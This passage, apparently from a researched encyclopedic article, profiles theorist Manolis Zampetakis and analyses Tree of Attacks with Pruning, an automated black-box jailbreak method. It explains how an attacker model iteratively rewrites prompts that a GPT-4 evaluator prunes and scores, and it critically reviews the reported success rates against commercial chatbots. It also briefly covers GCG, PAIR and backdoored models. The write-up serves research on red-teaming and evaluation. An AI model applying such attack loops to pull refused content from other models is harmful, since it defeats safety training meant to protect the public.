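# Manolis Zampetakis and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated jailbreak method

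## Zampetakis, his stated views and jailbreak research before TAP

Manolis Zampetakis, a theoretical computer scientist and assistant professor at Yale University, developed Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) with six co-authors. TAP is an automated method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model give information its developer trained it to refuse. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) showed that one language model could find jailbreaks for another, including GPT-4, usually within a few dozen attempts and without access to the target's inner workings. The paper came out as a preprint in December 2023 and was presented in 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. When the preprint came out, developers relied on training to keep public chatbots from helping with crime or misinformation. Until a few months earlier, finding a way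 around that training had mostly been skilled manual work.

### A career in theory

Zampetakis earned his first degree at the National Technical University of Athens, where he worked with Dimitris Fotakis, according to *Manolis Zampetakis*, an older version of his homepage. He then did a doctorate at MIT under Constantinos Daskalakis, a theorist known for work on the complexity of games, and a postdoc at Berkeley with the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan. His profile at Archimedes, a Greek research unit, also titled *Manolis Zampetakis*, lists two honours from his student years: a Google PhD Fellowship and a dissertation prize from SIGEcom, the computing society ACM's group on economics and computation. His homepage as of May 2026, *Manolis Zampetakis*, lists his interests as theoretical machine learning, statistics, optimization, computational complexity, game theory and mechanism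 design, but does not include AI safety.

His publications fit that description. The CSAuthors bibliography *Manolis Zampetakis* lists at least 66 papers from 2013 to 2025. Judging by the titles, only TAP and a paper on backdoors deal with language models.

One concerns truncated samples, in which observations outside some region are missing and statisticians don't know how many. Francis Galton studied an example in 1897. The register of American trotting horses included only those that covered a mile in two and a half minutes or less, and nobody kept times for the slower ones. Insurers' data is truncated too, because customers seldom report losses smaller than their deductible. In *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (2018), Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, including Zampetakis, gave an algorithm that recovers the mean and covariance of a normal distribution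 from such data. In *d* dimensions, and for an error of ε, it needs roughly *d*²/ε² samples, about as few as one would need without truncation. The region can have any shape, as long as it contains some fixed share of the distribution (1%, say) and one can check whether a given point lies inside it. They proved that without this check the task is impossible in general, even with infinitely many samples from a one-dimensional normal distribution. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (2019), by Zampetakis, Vasilis Kontonis and Christos Tzamos, describes the 2018 algorithm as the first with proven efficiency in both computing time and data, and shows what one can still do when the region is unknown but reasonably simple.

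The other result is a little closer to AI safety. In min-max optimization, two players share one function, *f*(*x*, *y*). One picks *x* to make it small and the other picks *y* to make it large. Training a neural network to withstand hostile inputs has this form, with the network's parameters as *x* and the attacker's tampering as *y*. Standard methods work when *f* is convex in *x* and concave in *y*, but neural networks rarely meet this condition, and without it a solution may not exist. Suppose *f* is (*x* − *y*)² and both players choose numbers between 0 and 1. The player choosing *y* does better farther from *x*, while the player choosing *x* does better closer to *y*, so they never settle. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis therefore looked for a weaker kind of solution in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), a point where neither player can gain more than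 ε by moving a distance of at most δ.

For small enough δ such points always exist. Finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient algorithm and, theorists suspect, none to be found. They also showed that any method that can only query *f* and its gradient needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. For plain minimization, the number of queries grows only in proportion to 1/ε. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) calls this a "landmark result". The proof needed constraints that tie the two players' choices together. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) showed that the problem is still hard when each player has a separate range to choose from.

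TAP's method has little in common with this work. It has no theorems, and its evidence comes from experiments on commercial chatbots. But some of the same people worked on both. Anay Mehrotra, TAP's first author, also wrote with Zampetakis on truncated data in 2024. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, including Zampetakis, proved under cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in a deliberately scrambled model where no efficient inspection would find it. Since then Zampetakis has worked mainly on theory. A 2025 paper he co-wrote, on when a treatment's effect can be determined from data, won a best paper award at the learning-theory conference COLT, according to *Katerina Mamali*, the homepage of one of his doctoral students.

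### Stated views on AI safety

Searches for Zampetakis's name in English and Greek found no interview, essay or open letter in which he discusses AI risk. The searches did not reach the lists of signatories on open letters, so he may have signed one written by someone else.

The closest thing to a stated view from Zampetakis is the "Broader Impact" statement at the end of the TAP paper, which belongs to all seven authors jointly. In it, Mehrotra and colleagues hope that the work will improve alignment, for instance if developers fine-tune their models on the prompts the method finds. They accept that other people could use it to obtain harmful content with fewer resources than before. They publish in full anyway because they believe open research on vulnerabilities draws attention and money to protecting these models, and that this protection matters more as the models' use spreads beyond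 isolated chatbots. As precautions, they reported their findings to the organisations concerned and released only a handful of working jailbreaks. They also note that running their code takes some technical knowledge.

That last point is in tension with the paper's introduction, which says that automated attacks reveal more serious flaws than manual ones partly because people with no understanding of language models can use them. Both claims may be true to a degree, since running a program is easier than inventing a jailbreak but harder than typing into a chat window, but the reassurance is weaker than it looks. The statement doesn't indicate who drafted it. It also takes no position on catastrophic risk, regulation or the pace of AI development, so it would be a stretch to read it as Zampetakis's personal view on any of these.

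### Safety training and why it failed

TAP's background is the state of chatbot security in 2023. Developers first train a large language model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Training a model to refuse is called safety training, and it often uses human ratings. People judge the model's answers, and the training rewards the kinds they prefer. For GPT-4, OpenAI also used red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Specialists from a range of fields wrote prompts that exposed the model's failures. This seemed to help, as OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

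Developers could add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Unlike safety training, a guardrail does not change the model itself. One example is Llama Guard, a small language model fine-tuned to label exchanges as safe or unsafe.

An attacker with white-box access to a model can read its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, like an ordinary ChatGPT user. If attacks needed white-box access, a company could protect its model just by keeping the parameters secret.

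Users had been sharing jailbreaks since ChatGPT's release, and one website let visitors vote for the best. In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why so many of these jailbreaks worked.

One was competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt so that refusing would go strongly against what the model learned from the first two. To test this, Wei and colleagues took an attack built on the idea and reversed its instructions. The original had worked on GPT-4 for 25% of their 32 test requests, and the reversed version worked for none. The attack therefore depended on what the instructions said, not just on the prompt being long or unusual.

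The other was mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. For example, GPT-4 was more vulnerable than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo to requests written in a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them, while GPT-4 could and gave harmful answers to about a third.

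Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control that made the request directly. GPT-4 answered 3% of the direct requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none, but for every one of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded on each model. On another 317 requests, which they had not seen while designing the attacks, their three best methods together succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Claude refused every attack based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against those, but other kinds of attack still worked.

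From this they argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, regardless of model size, and each new ability is another that safety training must cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a message cannot block it. They acknowledged that their evidence for the two causes was indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their training methods private. The diagnosis has held up reasonably well. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a leading hypothesis about why jailbreaks work, which researchers do not fully understand, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalization.

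Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings before publishing, and withheld the wording of their strongest attacks. Zampetakis and his co-authors later did something similar. Wei and colleagues also left open whether a machine could discover jailbreaks by itself, a question that was answered within weeks.

### Two automated predecessors

In late July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Earlier jailbreaks had depended on human ingenuity, and attempts to automate the search had done poorly. GCG uses a model's parameters to find which changes to a string of characters make a harmful answer more likely, and repeats this until it has a string that a user can attach to many requests. On Vicuna, an open model, it elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. More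 worryingly, strings found on open models also worked on closed ones whose parameters the researchers had never seen, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude.

They made a pessimistic comparison with computer vision, where years of research on adversarial inputs had produced defences that hardly anyone used. People avoided them because they were slow, made vision systems worse at their ordinary tasks and stopped only narrow kinds of attack.

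GCG had drawbacks as an attack, however. Its search needed white-box access, so anyone attacking a closed model had to search on an open one and hope that the result carried over. It also took a very large number of queries. The strings it produced were gibberish, which, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, made them easy to catch with a filter that measures how improbable a piece of text is.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, dealt with all three. Patrick Chao, Alexander Robey and four colleagues presented it in October 2023 in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. They wanted jailbreaks as readable as handwritten ones, without the labour of writing them by hand. In PAIR, one language model, the attacker, writes a prompt in ordinary language, and the target model answers it. A judge then scores the exchange. If the attempt has failed, the attacker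 receives the prompt, the answer and the score and tries again. PAIR needs only black-box access, so it works directly on closed commercial models. It often succeeded within twenty queries, and GCG needed more than 250 times as many, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

Each PAIR run follows a single line of revisions, so a poor early idea can use up the whole attempt. To limit the damage from a bad start, PAIR's designers chose to divide the available queries among many short runs, with three queries each in the version that Mehrotra and colleagues later used for comparison. But each new run starts without the results of the others. PAIR also didn't check prompts before sending them to the target, so it could use queries on prompts that had drifted away from the original request.

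## How Tree of Attacks with Pruning works

TAP keeps PAIR's loop of attacker, target and judge, but the attacker writes several revisions of each prompt instead of one. TAP also removes, before they reach the target, any prompts that have strayed from the original request.

### Three aims

Mehrotra and colleagues wanted a method that was automated, needed only black-box access and produced prompts with a natural meaning. Each of these properties affects what one can conclude about safety training from a successful attack.

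When a skilled person jailbreaks a model by hand, it is hard to tell whether the model is weak or the person is good. An automated method applies the same procedure to every request and every model, so researchers can compare failure rates. Black-box access lets them test the closed commercial models that most people use, and a successful attack shows that keeping those models' internals secret is not enough to protect them. Readable prompts get past a filter for gibberish, so the model's training or a more capable guardrail has to deal with them.

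The 2023 preprint by Mehrotra and colleagues writes the goal as an optimization problem. For a harmful request *G*, find the prompt *P* that maximizes

E[Judge(*G*, *R*)], subject to *P* being meaningful text,

where *R* is the target's answer to *P*. Judge is 0 if the answer is a refusal and 1 if it fully satisfies the request. The E stands for the average over the answers the target might give, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Nothing in this formula specifies how a successful answer should begin. Most earlier work tried to make the target open with an agreeable sentence, according to Robust Intelligence's *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023), a post by the security company where five of TAP's seven authors then worked. That is easy to check for, but it misses jailbreaks whose answers start some other way.

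With only black-box access, TAP cannot calculate which change to a prompt would raise the score. It has to search by trial and error.

### One round, step by step

Besides the target, TAP uses two models, an attacker and an evaluator. In the published experiments, the attacker was Vicuna-13B, a small open model that takes little compute to run, and the evaluator was GPT-4. The evaluator takes the place of PAIR's judge. It checks whether prompts are on topic and scores the target's answers.

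The attacker and evaluator both have to follow long records of earlier attempts, which favours capable models. But an attacker with strong safety training might refuse to write the prompts, and an evaluator might refuse to grade harmful material. GPT-4 was the evaluator even when it was also the target.

A run starts from the original request and repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt still in use. Before each revision, it writes a short assessment of what to change.
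2. The evaluator checks the new prompts, and TAP deletes any that no longer ask for the same information as the original request.
3. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. If an answer gets one, the run stops and returns the prompt that produced it.
4. If none does, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts, up to a fixed number, and deletes the rest. The next round revises the ones it kept.

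The prompts form a tree, with each revision branching off the prompt it came from. When the attacker revises a prompt, it receives the earlier prompts, answers and scores from that branch but not from separate branches, so it can try different ideas on different branches. Each query to the target starts a new conversation containing only the current prompt.

### The ceiling on queries

Three numbers set the size of the search. The branching factor *b* is how many revisions the attacker writes for each prompt, the width *w* is the maximum number of prompts TAP keeps after each round, and the depth *d* is the maximum number of rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues used *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10. They did not tune these values, so others might work better.

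Suppose every prompt stays on topic and none succeeds. The first round sends 4 queries. All 4 prompts survive, since there is room for 10, so the second round sends 4 × 4 = 16. TAP then keeps 10 of the 16, so the third and each later round sends 40. Over ten rounds, the total is 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries. In general, round *i* sends at most *b* × min(*b*^(*i*−1), *w*) queries. The paper gives a looser bound on the total, *w* × *b* × *d* = 400.

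Against GPT-4, TAP sent a mean of 28.8 queries. The difference arises because a run ends at its first success and because about half of the attacker's prompts were off topic, so TAP deleted them without sending them. If TAP deleted exactly half in each round, it would send 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries in the first four rounds, 30 in total, so the mean corresponds to roughly four rounds. The mean also includes failed runs, which tend to be the longest, so a typical successful run was probably shorter.

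The preprint justifies its choice of *b*, *w* and *d* by saying that, with half the prompts deleted, TAP's maximum number of queries would be close to PAIR's, which was 60. But after those first four rounds, an unsuccessful run would send 20 queries in each of the remaining six, bringing the total to 150. The higher limit made little difference on GPT-4, where TAP used fewer queries on average than PAIR. It could matter a lot on a harder target, because TAP can keep trying long after PAIR must stop. Against Claude 3 Opus, for example, TAP averaged 116.2 queries per request.

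These counts cover only queries to the target. Each prompt that TAP sends also takes at least one call to the attacker and two to the evaluator. Mehrotra and colleagues leave out those calls partly to match how PAIR's designers counted, and partly because a real attacker would want to avoid sending the target a burst of requests that its operator could notice. They put the full cost, with GPT-4 as evaluator, at under $3 per harmful request for each of the commercial models they list.

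### PAIR and Tree of Thoughts

With *b* = 1 and no pruning, TAP becomes PAIR. Each prompt has one revision, so the tree is a single chain, and every prompt the attacker writes goes to the target. Adding branching and pruning to PAIR takes a few more lines of code.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR as many short chains, as its designers recommend, and found that the first prompts in different chains often followed nearly identical strategies. They suspect this was because the attacker started every chain with the same information. In TAP, the attacker gets the same record only four times before the branches diverge, and a branch can continue for ten rounds.

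The tree structure has a precedent in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which used it to help language models solve problems. The method built on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. One test was the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 solved 4% of the games, and about 60% of its attempts had already gone wrong at the first step. When the model instead proposed several first steps, judged which could still lead to 24, and continued from the best five, it solved 74%.

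PAIR's chains are vulnerable to bad starts in the same way. But while the model has to guess whether an unfinished solution is promising in the Game of 24, every prompt in TAP's tree is complete, so TAP can try it on the target. The preprint described TAP as using tree-of-thought reasoning. In the version published in 2024, Mehrotra and colleagues explain that the technique does not apply directly, because writing a jailbreak does not break down into intermediate steps, and they call branching and pruning an adaptation of the idea.

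### What branching and pruning contribute

To measure the effects of the two changes separately, Mehrotra and colleagues removed one at a time and tested each resulting version against GPT-4 Turbo on 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Version of TAP | Success rate | Mean queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, up to 40 repeats | 48% | 33.1 |

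It is no surprise that TAP sends more queries without the off-topic check. The lower success rate is odder, since the target receives everything it would have received before and more besides. The explanation lies in step 4, which this version still carries out. TAP has only ten places for the next round, and off-topic prompts can fill them and push out better ones. If a round produces more than ten off-topic prompts, TAP may delete every prompt that was still asking for the right thing. (A sentence in the 2024 paper describes this version's success rate as higher, but that is a slip. The table in the same paper and the preprint's discussion both have it lower.)

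Mehrotra and colleagues found that when the attacker's previous prompt on a branch was off topic, its next prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off topic too.

The drop from 84% to 72% is six requests out of 50, which could be chance. The reduction in queries is much clearer, as the full method needed fewer than half as many.

Without branching, TAP succeeded on 18 fewer requests, a drop too large to attribute to chance. This version follows a single chain of ten rounds, so it can send at most ten queries per run. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers ran it up to 40 times per request and counted any success. It still did barely better than PAIR, which succeeded on 44% of requests with an average of 47.1 queries. These figures suggest that most of TAP's advantage in success rate comes from branching.

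But the comparison may exaggerate that advantage. The version without branching failed on 26 of the 50 requests, and each failure should have used all 40 repeats. For the overall mean to be as low as 33.1, those repeats must have averaged fewer than two queries each, out of a possible ten. Most chains therefore ended almost at once. The off-topic check probably ended them, because a chain has only one current prompt, and deleting it leaves nothing to revise. If so, the test did not really compare a tree with long chains of revisions. Branching helps partly by providing spare prompts, so that the search can continue after pruning.

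Ranking the failed prompts seems to matter much less. In another test, the evaluator gave only a pass or a fail instead of a score from 1 to 10. Since a pass ends the run, every prompt that reached step 4 had the same score, and TAP in effect chose at random which ones to keep. It succeeded on 86% of requests with 23.4 queries, practically the same as before. Many runs may have ended before TAP had more than ten prompts to choose from, so ranking could still help against a more resistant target.

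TAP also did not depend heavily on the instructions given to the attacker. With simpler instructions that left out the detailed examples, it succeeded on 82%, although it needed 35 queries on average.

### Dependence on the evaluator

Replacing the evaluator had a far larger effect. With GPT-4 Turbo still as the target, using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4 as the evaluator reduced TAP's success rate from 84% to 4% and the mean number of queries from 22.5 to 4.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave top scores to answers that did not contain the requested content, so runs stopped early and returned prompts that did not work. A simple program that counted any answer without stock refusal phrases as a jailbreak failed in the same way and also had a 4% success rate.

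TAP uses few queries because it stops at the first success. This also makes a lenient evaluator especially damaging, because a single false success ends the search. An evaluator that is too strict wastes queries, but the search continues.

The test somewhat favoured GPT-4 because GPT-4 also made the final judgement of whether each run had succeeded. When GPT-4 was the evaluator, this judgement largely confirmed its own earlier scores, while other evaluators' scores had to match GPT-4's. That may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to 4%.

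Llama Guard, a guardrail model, did better as an evaluator than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it only scored answers and did not check whether prompts were on topic. With Llama Guard, TAP succeeded on 26% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo and 62% against Vicuna, but the GPT-4 Turbo runs took 78.7 queries on average. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that a few small models, each trained to recognise particular kinds of harm, might together match GPT-4 as an evaluator, but they did not test this. In their reported experiments, a small open model was good enough to write the attacks, but only GPT-4 reliably identified successful ones.

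## What the tests showed about safety training

Mehrotra and colleagues tried TAP on nine models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the results describe what safety training achieved at the time.

Two of the targets were small open models, Vicuna-13B and Meta's Llama-2-Chat-7B. The others were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), Google (PaLM-2 and Gemini Pro) and Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus). Claude was added later because Anthropic had not answered an earlier request for access.

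The main test set, AdvBench Subset, has 50 requests for harmful information in 32 categories. PAIR's designers picked them from a larger collection published with GCG. PAIR and TAP both used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The researchers limited the targets' answers to 150 tokens, or a little over 100 words. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

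A success rate here is the share of requests for which a method found at least one working prompt. Most individual prompts failed. Against GPT-4, TAP sent about 1,440 prompts in all and succeeded on 45 requests, or one for every 32 prompts.

### TAP against PAIR

| Target | TAP, graded by GPT-4 | PAIR, graded by GPT-4 | TAP, graded by people | PAIR, graded by people | TAP, mean queries | PAIR, mean queries |
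|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% | 16.2 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% | 22.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% | 28.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 56% | 80% | 68% | 23.1 | 37.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 81% | 76% | 62% | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 86% | 70% | 62% | 16.2 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% | 116.2 | 55.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 84% | 82% | 11.8 | 14.7 |
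| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 66.4 | 60.0 |

(An early version of the paper gives PAIR's mean on GPT-4 as 37.7 queries in the text. That is the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure from the next column of its table.)

TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on every target and needed fewer queries on most of them. The test used only 50 requests, however, so chance could explain some of the difference. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded 90% of the time (95% confidence interval about 79% to 96%) and PAIR 60% (about 46% to 72%). These intervals don't overlap, so TAP's lead on GPT-4 is probably real, at least by GPT-4's own grading. The intervals for GPT-4o do overlap, so TAP's lead there is less certain.

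A second set of requests supports the main result. After the first experiments, the researchers had an uncensored open model write variations on the AdvBench requests, and kept 123 that fitted their categories. TAP succeeded on 89% of these against GPT-4 and PAIR on 60%, almost the same as before. Against GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 85% and 52%, against GPT-3.5 Turbo 90% and 73%, and against PaLM-2 91% and 82%. Both methods reached 99% on Vicuna but again rarely succeeded against Llama-2, at 6% and 1%. The researchers could not have tuned TAP to the new set, because they designed the method before the set existed. But the requests were variations on the old ones, so the test doesn't show how TAP would do on a different kind of request. The researchers also lacked the resources to include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

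PAIR's Gemini Pro result looks wrong or incomplete. No whole number of successes out of 50 gives the reported 81% success rate. And if PAIR used its full 60 queries on each of the 19% of requests where it failed, those failures alone would put the mean above the reported 11.3. Some runs probably ended early or went missing. The results on the second set are more plausible. TAP succeeded on 99% of requests, using 11.6 queries on average, and PAIR succeeded on 92%, using 30.1.

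On Claude 3 Opus, TAP's success rate was more than double PAIR's, but TAP also sent more than twice as many queries because its limit was higher. TAP sent about 194 queries per success and PAIR about 229, so they were similarly efficient. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They discuss a study in which the new method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while GCG was judged on a single answer per request. More attempts raise a success rate even if the method is no better. TAP's higher rate on Claude shows what more queries could achieve, but it is weak evidence that branching and pruning helped.

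### How reliable the grades were

GPT-4 steered the search and graded the results, so its mistakes could inflate the success rates. As a check, Mehrotra and colleagues graded the answers themselves, following the guidelines of Wei and colleagues and without knowing which method had produced each answer. TAP's success rate fell on seven of the nine targets. It fell from 90% to 74% on GPT-4, from 94% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 96% to 76% on Gemini Pro and from 60% to 42% on Claude 3 Opus. TAP still did better than PAIR on every target, but its average lead shrank from about 20 percentage points to 13. The 14-point lead on GPT-4, taken alone, could be due to chance.

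The paper reports that GPT-4, as a judge, had a false positive rate (the share of non-jailbreaks it accepted) of 13% and a false negative rate (the share of real jailbreaks it missed) of zero. Neither figure fits the published results. When GPT-4 was also the target, the judge accepted 45 answers and the human graders accepted 37, so the judge must have accepted at least 8 of the 13 answers that people rejected, or 62%. In three cases people counted more successes than the judge did, so it must have missed some. The largest of these gaps was for PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, where people accepted 58% of the answers and the judge accepted 44%.

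The 13% may come from a sample with many plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The answers that TAP returns are much harder to grade. The search ends the first time GPT-4 gives a 10, so it collects GPT-4's mistakes along with the real jailbreaks. People may also have applied a stricter standard than GPT-4 did, in which case some of the "errors" are disagreements about what counts as harmful.

The judge was also more lenient with some targets than others. It accepted at least 14 of the 15 PaLM-2 answers that people rejected, but for Claude 3 Opus it accepted at least 9 of 29. Ranking models by the GPT-4 grades is therefore risky. PaLM-2 and Vicuna tie at 98% in those grades, but people put PaLM-2 at 70% and Vicuna at 84%. Chouldechova and colleagues show how large the effect can be with an invented example. Two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge grades 80% of each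 system's answers correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to have a success rate of 60% and the other 46%.

The human grades are the better guide, even though the method's inventors did the grading. By those grades, TAP found jailbreaks for 70% to 88% of the requests on every commercial model tested except Claude 3 Opus.

### Reusing prompts and adding a guardrail

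A jailbreak found on one model often worked on another. Of the 42 that TAP found on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, 31 on Gemini Pro and 24 on GPT-4, but only 10 worked on PaLM-2, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama-2. These counts are generous, because Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each prompt ten times, to allow for randomness in its grading, and counted a success if any of the grades was favourable.

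A model that resisted jailbreak prompts found on other models could still be vulnerable to a direct attack. PaLM-2 resisted most of these transferred prompts, but TAP succeeded on at least 70% of requests when it attacked PaLM-2 directly. An attacker whose old prompt fails can run a new search against the target model.

PAIR's prompts transferred about as often as TAP's, and GCG's transferred much less often. Of 50 GCG strings found on Vicuna, 4 worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and none on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. Zou and colleagues had far more success with GCG a few months earlier, and Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had updated its models in the meantime. If so, developers could defend against known strings fairly quickly, but TAP's readable prompts still worked.

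They also tested a guardrail, Llama Guard, which checked each answer and replaced any it classed as unsafe with a refusal. It made little difference. By GPT-4's grading, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4, down from 90%, and on 96% against GPT-4o, up from 94%. The mean number of queries needed for GPT-4o did rise, from 16.2 to 50.0. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP's success rate fell from 60% to 44%.

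Llama Guard was much smaller than the models it was protecting, so it may have missed harmful content that they could write and GPT-4 could recognise. Wei and colleagues had warned of this weakness. But some of the answers that Llama Guard let through may have been harmless ones that GPT-4 wrongly counted as jailbreaks. Humans graded only the tests without the filter, so their grades can't show whether this happened.

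The comparison with PAIR in this test is unreliable. On Claude 3 Opus with the filter, PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests and TAP on 44%, a difference of two requests. But PAIR succeeded on only 24% without the filter. Blocking some of a model's answers should not double an attack's success rate, so something else must have changed between the runs. PAIR's query counts on the seven older targets are also too low. Against Llama-2 it failed on 96% of requests, and each failure should have used 60 queries, yet it averaged only 15.7. PAIR seems to have had a much smaller query budget on these targets, so its 39% success rate on GPT-4 with the filter, against TAP's 84%, understates what it could do.

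### "Universal", and easier on more capable models

When the preprint came out, Robust Intelligence announced that the findings "suggest that this vulnerability is universal across LLM technology", and that it saw no obvious fix. The same announcement advertised the company's product for filtering models' inputs and outputs. Yaron Singer, the company's chief executive and one of TAP's authors, made a more modest claim to the trade site Techstrong.ai (*Researchers Use AI in New Automated LLM Jailbreaking Method*, 2023). He said that the method "can be applied to any model", which is true of any method that needs only black-box access but doesn't mean that it will succeed.

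The results support "universal" in the sense that every model tested had some jailbreak, since TAP found at least two on each of the nine targets. They contradict the stronger reading, that an attacker could get an answer to nearly any request from any model in a few dozen tries. TAP succeeded on only 2 of 50 requests against Llama-2, one of the six models in the preprint. Later, by human grading, it failed on more than half of the requests against Claude 3 Opus, even though it sent that model four times as many queries as it sent GPT-4.

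Mehrotra and colleagues also concluded in the preprint that "More capable LLMs are easier to break", based on how Llama-2 compared with the GPT models and PaLM-2. Llama-2 refused every request for harmful information in their handwritten prompts, even when refusing meant ignoring other instructions, such as one to avoid negative words. A model that follows instructions more faithfully gives an attacker more to exploit. This fits the idea of competing objectives, since the attacks rely on the model's training to be helpful.

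The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for a trend is poor. Vicuna was also a small model and was among the easiest to break, and the preprint notes in its discussion of transfer that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are harder to jailbreak than Vicuna. Success rates judged by humans don't rise steadily across OpenAI's models, with 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74% for GPT-4, 76% for GPT-4 Turbo and 88% for GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, was the hardest commercial target by a wide margin. How a developer trained its model seems to have mattered more than how capable the model was, but the tests can't show which part of the training made the difference.

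Llama-2's resistance did not extend to GCG, which succeeded on 54% of requests. Mehrotra and colleagues took this figure from PAIR's designers. GCG had the advantage of white-box access and used about 256,000 queries per request, nearly 4,000 times as many as TAP. But anyone could download Llama-2, so attackers could realistically have had white-box access.

Chouldechova and colleagues used an even simpler method. They sent Llama-2-7B a different set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, 50 times each, at a high temperature that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. That figure isn't comparable with TAP's 4%, because many of the requests were mild and complying with some would have broken no provider's rules. But the result does suggest that Llama-2's refusals depended on settings such as temperature, which was zero in TAP's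 tests.

TAP's query counts on Llama-2 also suggest a weakness in the attacker model, Vicuna. Nearly every run failed, and a failed run would have sent about 150 queries if TAP had deleted half of the prompts in each round, as it did on other targets. The actual mean was 66.4, so TAP must have deleted a larger share, perhaps because Vicuna drifted further off topic after repeated refusals. An attacker that stayed closer to the request might have done better.

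### What this means for safety training

Safety training had an effect. GPT-4 refused or deflected most of TAP's prompts, even though Vicuna had written them to get past that training. But an automated attacker needs only one success. If a model complies with each prompt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that refuses 97% of the time has about a 95% chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts. Refusal rates that look good against ordinary users therefore offer little protection against a program that keeps trying. The same reasoning applies to TAP, although its attempts aren't independent, since each round builds on the last.

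The Llama-2 results show that safety training could stop this particular attack. But a model could also stop it by refusing every request, which would make the model useless. The tests included no harmless requests, so they didn't measure how often each target refused them. Mehrotra and colleagues left open whether developers could protect models from readable jailbreaks without making their ordinary answers worse.

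### Getting an answer and getting real help

TAP's tests measured whether a model answered and whether the answer looked harmful to GPT-4 or to the researchers, but not whether it would have helped someone do harm. Nobody checked whether the instructions were correct or complete, or whether an attacker could have found the same material with a search engine. The graders saw only about the first hundred words of each answer. Several answers that the paper prints as successes are general overviews like those in encyclopedias and consumer-safety leaflets.

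Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure part of what was missing. Checking whether dangerous instructions work is difficult and itself dangerous, so they used questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, by instruction or by further training, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost:

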